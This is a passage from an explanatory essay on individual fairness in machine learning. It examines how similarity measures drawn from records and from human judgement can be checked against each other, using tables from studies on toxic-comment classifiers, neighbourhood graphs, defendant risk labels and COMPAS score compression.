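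Ilvento leaves the question of who the arbiters should be to philosophers, policymakers and society, but asks whether historically disadvantaged groups should choose some of the arbiters. Such arbiters might know what the records leave out and notice assumptions that others take for granted. The studies of crime and disorder suggest that people sometimes hold stereotypes about their own group, so these arbiters' judgements would still need checking for bias.

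Ilvento also asks whether candidates should have to pass a test for bias. This would be difficult. The neighbourhood experiment detected bias by comparing groups of people who saw different residents in the same place, but a single candidate who saw both versions would probably notice what the test was about. Someone would also have to decide which uses of race count as bias, and people who disagree about affirmative action would disagree about that.

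The merging rule determines how much influence each arbiter has. Suppose disadvantaged groups choose three arbiters on a panel of ten. Under minmerge, any one of the three can require the lender to treat two applicants alike. Under the median, the other seven can outvote them on every pair.

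## Checking one source of similarity against the other

Some researchers compute similarity from records and others ask people to judge it, but they seldom test their measures against each other. More often, they train a model to follow one measure and then score the model against that same measure. A high score shows that the training worked, but not that the measure is right.

### How a wrong measure earns a high score

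If a lender's measure puts equally reliable borrowers far apart because they live in different districts, an auditor who applies the same measure will find nothing wrong. Testing the model on new applicants won't reveal the problem either, because the auditor computes their distances with the same measure.

Consistency is the most popular fairness score based on similarity, according to the survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022). For each person, the evaluator finds the k others with the most similar recorded features, averages the model's predictions for them, and takes the difference between that average and the model's prediction for the person. Consistency is 1 minus the mean of these differences.

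The result depends on who counts as nearest. Applicant A's closest match was B by cosine similarity and C by Euclidean distance. If k is 1 and a model approves A and B but refuses C, A's treatment looks perfectly consistent under cosine similarity and completely inconsistent under Euclidean distance. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* reports that Waller and colleagues (2025) raised this concern and another about the averaging. For example, a person with a prediction of 0.5 has a difference of zero from the average of two neighbours at 0.1 and 0.9, even though neither neighbour gets similar treatment. The paper still uses the score because it is simple.

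Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, use a version of the score that gives closer neighbours more weight. They test their models on people who were not in the training data, but they find those people's neighbours in the same feature representation that they used for the fairness training, so an error in the representation affects both training and testing. They say that the score has meaning only relative to the chosen graph and reference population. Anyone who has no neighbour within the cut-off is compared only with themselves and automatically gets a perfect score, so Zhao and Ng also report how many people have neighbours.

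A test with an invented "true" distance has a similar limit. Olson and colleagues used simulated experts, so their test could confirm only that the method recovers a distance of the kind it assumes.

Dorner and colleagues measured how much a model's fairness score can depend on testing it with the same similarity measure used in training. They trained models to detect toxic online comments, with a penalty for treating two versions of a comment differently when the versions mentioned different demographic groups. Two of the methods for creating these versions swapped words, using either a list of 50 terms or a much longer list. A third, style transfer, used a neural network to rewrite the parts of a comment that mentioned a group. The table shows how often each model gave both versions the same label.

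| Pairs used in training | Tested on 50-term pairs | Tested on longer-list pairs | Tested on style-transfer pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 81.3% | 76.7% |
| 50-term list | 98.3% | 89.1% | 86.3% |
| Longer list | 93.1% | 98.2% | 90.5% |
| Style transfer | 95.3% | 97.1% | 95.4% |

The model trained with the 50-term list treated the two members of a pair differently in 1.7% of pairs made from that list, but in 13.7% of the style-transfer pairs. An evaluator with only the list would have missed most of the problem. The model trained on style transfer did well on all three kinds of pair, so training on one kind can produce fair treatment of the others. Still, software made all three kinds by swapping one group for another, so their agreement doesn't show that people would accept any of the pairs as similar.

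### Neighbourhood records against residents' ratings

Xu and colleagues compared the two sources almost by accident. One of their five datasets included a fairness graph built from residents' safety ratings on Niche.com. REDRESS, one of the methods they wanted to test, learns from rankings, which this kind of graph can't provide because it treats all linked neighbourhoods as equally similar. They therefore trained REDRESS on the similarity of the recorded features and scored it against the residents' graph, as they did every other method. The result shows whether training a model to be fair according to recorded features also makes it fairer according to residents' ratings.

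This score is also called consistency, but it uses the residents' links instead of the nearest records. It is the percentage of linked pairs that get the same prediction, violent or not violent. The table shows results for three types of neural network, with the spread over five random splits of the data. The last column is for models that received fairness hints learned from the residents' graph.

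| Network | Accuracy of ordinary model | Agreement, ordinary model | Agreement, trained towards feature similarity | Agreement, given the human graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 73.8% | 54.8 ± 0.2 | 54.1 ± 1.0 | 62.8 ± 2.7 |
| GraphSAGE | 82.2% | 62.1 ± 0.5 | 61.5 ± 1.9 | 62.3 ± 1.0 |
| GAT | 73.7% | 55.2 ± 0.8 | 53.6 ± 1.2 | 64.0 ± 2.7 |

Training towards feature similarity did not increase any model's agreement with the residents. Agreement fell by 0.6 to 1.6 points, about as much as the results varied between splits. A second version of REDRESS with extra layers also scored below the ordinary model each time, by 3.3 points on GAT. But Xu and colleagues do not report how closely REDRESS followed the features on this dataset. On the ArXiv citations, REDRESS had barely changed agreement with the features. If the same happened here, the training may have had too little effect to move the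 models either closer to the residents or further from them.

The human graph raised agreement by 8 points on GCN and 9 on GAT, but by only 0.2 on GraphSAGE. These gains are partly circular, because the hints and the test came from the same ratings. The ordinary GraphSAGE model reached 62.1% agreement without any ratings, so changing the type of network raised agreement nearly as much as adding human judgement did. It was also the most accurate of the three. Because residents rate safety and the model predicts violence, some of the agreement probably reflects accurate prediction rather than fairness.

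Access to the human graph was not enough either. The fair-representation method that first used these ratings scored 52.2%, 56.8% and 54.1% on the three networks, below the ordinary model on all three.

All of these figures are low. A model that called a random half of the neighbourhoods violent would score about 50%. One that called none of them violent would score 100%, so the score has to be read together with accuracy. We can't tell from the low agreement which source is at fault. The ratings may be biased for or against Black neighbourhoods, and the crime records that define "violent" have their own distortions.

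The experiment is a weak guide to decisions about people. Its units are neighbourhoods, and its human judgements come from website reviews by people who never compared two places. Its spreads are also wide, reaching 4.9 points when Xu and colleagues combined hints with REDRESS. The experiment shows that following one source need not improve agreement with the other, but it does not reliably estimate how much the two differ.

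### People checking machine-made pairs

Dorner and colleagues compared the two sources more directly by showing people the pairs of comments that the software had produced. The software's implicit rule is that two comments deserve the same treatment if they differ only in the group they mention. The team showed each of 720 pairs, 240 each from word swapping, style transfer and the language model GPT-3, to nine paid workers. The workers could say that a moderator should treat both comments alike, that deleting one would require deleting the other but not the reverse, or that treating them differently was acceptable.

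| Source of the pair | Answers that called different treatment unfair | Pairs for which most workers said so |
|---|---|---|
| Word swapping | 85.9% | 97.5% |
| Style transfer | 85.2% | 96.2% |
| GPT-3 | 83.2% | 93.7% |

These pairs covered only three exchanges: male and female, Christian and Muslim, and Black and white. When the team drew 500 pairs from the full pool, which included many more groups, most workers wanted equal treatment for only 78.8% of the pairs, so about a fifth of those the software had proposed as similar failed the human check. The wording is unlikely to explain the difference. The team asked workers in the second study what the average American would think, but workers in the first study had answered both for themselves and for the average American, with almost the same results. How well the rule appeared to work therefore depended heavily on which pairs people saw.

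The rejected pairs differ in ways the rule doesn't account for. Word swapping changed "white house" to "black house" and produced text describing Barack Obama as white. In another pair, a teasing remark to "you boys" became one to "you Hindus", which many workers thought could be mocking. GPT-3 sometimes wrote a comment unrelated to the original.

The team then used the human judgements to test trained models, which avoids the circularity of the earlier table. Of the 500 pairs, they counted only those for which most workers wanted equal treatment. An ordinary model gave both comments the same label in 82.1% of these pairs. Training on the 50-term list raised this to 92.8%, training on the longer list to 95.8%, and training on the full pool to 96.5%. Although the software's rule made mistakes, it made the models much fairer by the workers' standard.

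Human judgement added little to that result. Dorner and colleagues used their learned model of the workers' answers to remove doubtful pairs from the pool before training, but the score rose only to 97.4%, a difference within the margin of error. They suggest that most pairs in the pool were already sound and that the model missed many of the bad ones.

But a model can score well while getting worse at telling toxic comments from harmless ones, as another of their experiments shows. They added 10,000 deliberately wrong pairs to the training pool, each matching a toxic comment with a harmless one. A model trained on this pool treated 97.8% of the approved pairs alike, slightly more than before. But its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on toxic and on harmless comments, fell from 85.9% to 71.1%, with large differences between runs. Using the learned model of human judgement to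 remove pairs from the pool brought balanced accuracy back up to 79.3%.

A test that contains only similar pairs therefore cannot detect a measure under which too many people count as similar. This error forces a lender to give Ana and Chloe the same chance of a loan. Detecting it requires pairs that people consider different, or a separate check on accuracy.

The human judgements also have limits. Workers wanted equal treatment in 70.9% of individual answers about the 500 pairs, compared with 78.8% of majority votes, so voting hid a good deal of dissent. The workers all lived in the United States, and to take part they had to give the expected answer to nine of ten questions that the researchers considered fairly obvious. The researchers added this check to keep out bots and careless workers, but it may also have excluded people with sincere minority views. Dorner and colleagues warn against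 using the labels directly to judge fairness in high-stakes systems, and recommend adding judgements from experts and from the people affected.

### Opposite risk labels for similar defendants

Researchers can also test a similarity measure by asking people about decisions that should look unfair if the measure is right. In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) selected 14 pairs of real defendants with highly similar criminal histories from Maryland court records. In each pair, a model had labelled one defendant "low-risk" and the other "high-risk" for a violent offence. The researchers asked 234 people whether the high-risk label was fair compared with the other defendant's low-risk label. They reasoned that if the similarity measure is good, people should call the difference unfair, so each answer of "fair" is evidence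 against the measure.

All participants saw the class of the current charge, the type of offence, and the numbers of previous arrests and convictions. One group saw nothing else, and three other groups also saw each defendant's race, sex or age group.

| Shown besides criminal history | Participants | "Fair" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61 | 54.0% |
| Race | 57 | 55.9% |
| Sex | 56 | 54.2% |
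| Age group | 60 | 58.5% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The largest, between age and no demographic information, had a p-value of 0.064, or 0.38 after correction for the six comparisons. Age could still matter, because even if all the answers were independent, the data would fit anything from no difference to a rise of about nine percentage points. The two defendants differed in race, sex and age group in ten of the pairs and shared all three in the other four, and combining the two kinds of pair could make an effect look smaller.

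A significant result would also have been hard to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues planned to treat a rise in "fair" answers as a reason to leave the feature out, because the measure that included it would look worse. But people who accept unequal labels once they know the defendants' ages may consider age a relevant difference that the measure should count.

The result for the first group, who saw only criminal histories, matters more for the choice between records and human judgement. These participants accepted opposite labels 54% of the time for defendants with highly similar records. By the researchers' reasoning, this is strong evidence against a similarity measure based on criminal history alone.

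There are more innocent explanations. In the example the researchers print, one defendant had one previous conviction and the other had two, and some people may consider that difference enough. The labels also don't show how far apart the scores were. The model gave scores from 0 to 1 and the cut-off was about 0.40, so scores of 0.39 and 0.41 would produce opposite labels. Participants could also earn a bonus meant to keep their answers in line with common sense, which may have led some to guess what others would say.

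Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a similarity measure for risk assessment should count age and sex but ignore race. The participants' ratings cannot support this distinction, because they showed no significant effect of any of the three. The support for it comes from the participants' written reasons and from legal and moral argument.

Participants could explain their answers for a small extra payment. In 11 of the 13 explanations that mentioned race, they called the labels unfair and gave race no weight. They did the same with sex in 11 of the 21 explanations that mentioned it. But in 41 of the 66 explanations that mentioned age, they used it to defend the unequal labels, often arguing that a younger person is less mature and has more years left in which to offend. The samples are small and self-selected, but the pattern fits the answers to a separate question about what a risk model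 should use as input, where 35.5% of participants would allow age, 17.5% sex and 6.0% race.

The legal argument is that American courts scrutinise government classifications by race most strictly, those by sex less strictly, and those by age least strictly. The researchers add that age and sex are related to rates of violence. They acknowledge that some studies find such links for race, but cite work that attributes the link to disadvantaged communities. They argue that a fairness measure should not build in the effects of past discrimination.

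A hypothetical case supports leaving race out of the similarity measure. Two defendants are identical except that one is Black and labelled high-risk, while the other is white and labelled low-risk. A measure that ignores race puts them at distance 0, which exposes the discrimination, whereas one that includes race might put them far enough apart to excuse the different labels. This is a good reason not to treat race as a difference that justifies unequal treatment. But it doesn't settle how to compare people whose records unequal policing has distorted, or students whose cultures steer them into different subjects. In those cases, a correct comparison may require knowing each person's group.

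### Passing the test by shrinking every score

Even a measure taken directly from people can make a poor test if the evaluator checks the wrong output. Shah demonstrated this with risk scores for defendants in the COMPAS data. The procedure, called score compression, pulls every score h towards one half:

new score = ½ + α(h − ½).

With α = 0.1, scores of 0.70 and 0.40 become 0.52 and 0.49. The gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.03, which is below the limits of 0.039 and 0.063 that Shah obtained from respondents. But no score crosses 0.5, so if a court treats everyone above 0.5 as high-risk, its decision stays the same for every defendant.

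The table compares compression with a model that Shah trained to respect the same limits. Violations are the share of similar pairs whose scores differ by more than the limit. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the actual outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better.

| Model | Violations | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 22.1% | 68.1% | 0.211 |
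| Compressed, α = 0.5 | 2.0% | 68.1% | 0.224 |
| Compressed, α = 0.1 | 0.0% | 68.1% | 0.244 |
| Trained to the limits | 3.4% | 67.2% | 0.218 |

Compression with α = 0.1 removed every violation that Shah observed. An evaluator who looked only at violations and accuracy would prefer either compressed version to the model trained for fairness. But the fully compressed scores have a Brier score of 0.244, barely better than the 0.25 that would come from giving everyone a score of 0.5, so they have lost almost all their value as estimates of risk.

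The trick works only when scores are separate from decisions. In Dwork and colleagues' original definition, the number is a person's actual chance of an outcome, so compressing the numbers would change how people are treated. Chances of 70% and 40%, for example, would become 52% and 49%. When a cut-off turns scores into decisions, the fairness test has to cover the decisions as well.

The violations are also hard to interpret, because the similarity measure was altered after it was fitted. Shah fitted it to annotators' answers using features that included sex and the degree of the charge. The training comparison replaced those features with two COMPAS scores but kept the same weights, and Shah acknowledges that the resulting distances no longer have the meaning that the annotators' answers gave them. The point about compression still holds, since shrinking the scores would reduce violations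 under any measure with fixed limits above zero.

### What a sound test needs

None of these experiments had all three things a convincing test would need: judgements not used to build the measure, more than one panel, and an outcome that depends on neither the panel nor the features.

Wang and colleagues, who compared learned weights with Euclidean distance, partly met the first condition by testing the weights on held-out defendants. But the same people had rated all the defendants, so any bias those raters shared would have helped the learned measure pass. A stricter test would use new raters as well as new defendants, and the new raters should not know what distances the measure assigns.

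The choice of pairs matters as much, because random pairs of applicants are mostly dissimilar and would reveal little. A lender could instead show a new panel 200 pairs that its formula places close together and 200 that it places far apart. Suppose the panel judges 40 of the close pairs dissimilar and 20 of the distant pairs similar. The formula would force equal treatment on people who differ in those 40 pairs, and would permit unequal treatment of similar people in the other 20, which Ilvento considers the more serious error. The lender could then look for what the 40 close pairs have in common, such as gap years or postcodes.

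A second panel shows how much agreement to expect from a formula. People agree only moderately about similarity (Shah's kappa values were about 0.5), so no formula can match every judge. If two panels agree with each other on 80% of the pairs, a formula that agrees with each of them on 78% is nearly as close to either panel as the panels are to each other. If it agrees on only 60%, it is missing something that both panels recognise. The panels should differ in background, because similar panels tend to perform alike. For instance, the former jurors in Wang and colleagues' study predicted reoffending about as accurately as participants in two earlier studies of the same task, who were right 62.1% and 60.2% of the time.

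Human judgements and records can agree because they share an error. A panel that reads arrest counts will often agree with a formula based on arrest counts, and both may appear to predict new arrests. An independent check needs an outcome from a different source, such as the laboratory results in Obermeyer and colleagues' study of medical costs.

A lender could check whether applicants at distance 0 repay at similar rates. If one kind of applicant among them repays 95% of the time and another 70%, the formula has left out something relevant to the loan. However, the lender observes repayment only for people it approves, so it would have to approve some applicants it would normally refuse. Repayment rates can show that applicants who cared for a sick parent repay less often, but people still have to make the moral decision about whether to count that difference against them.
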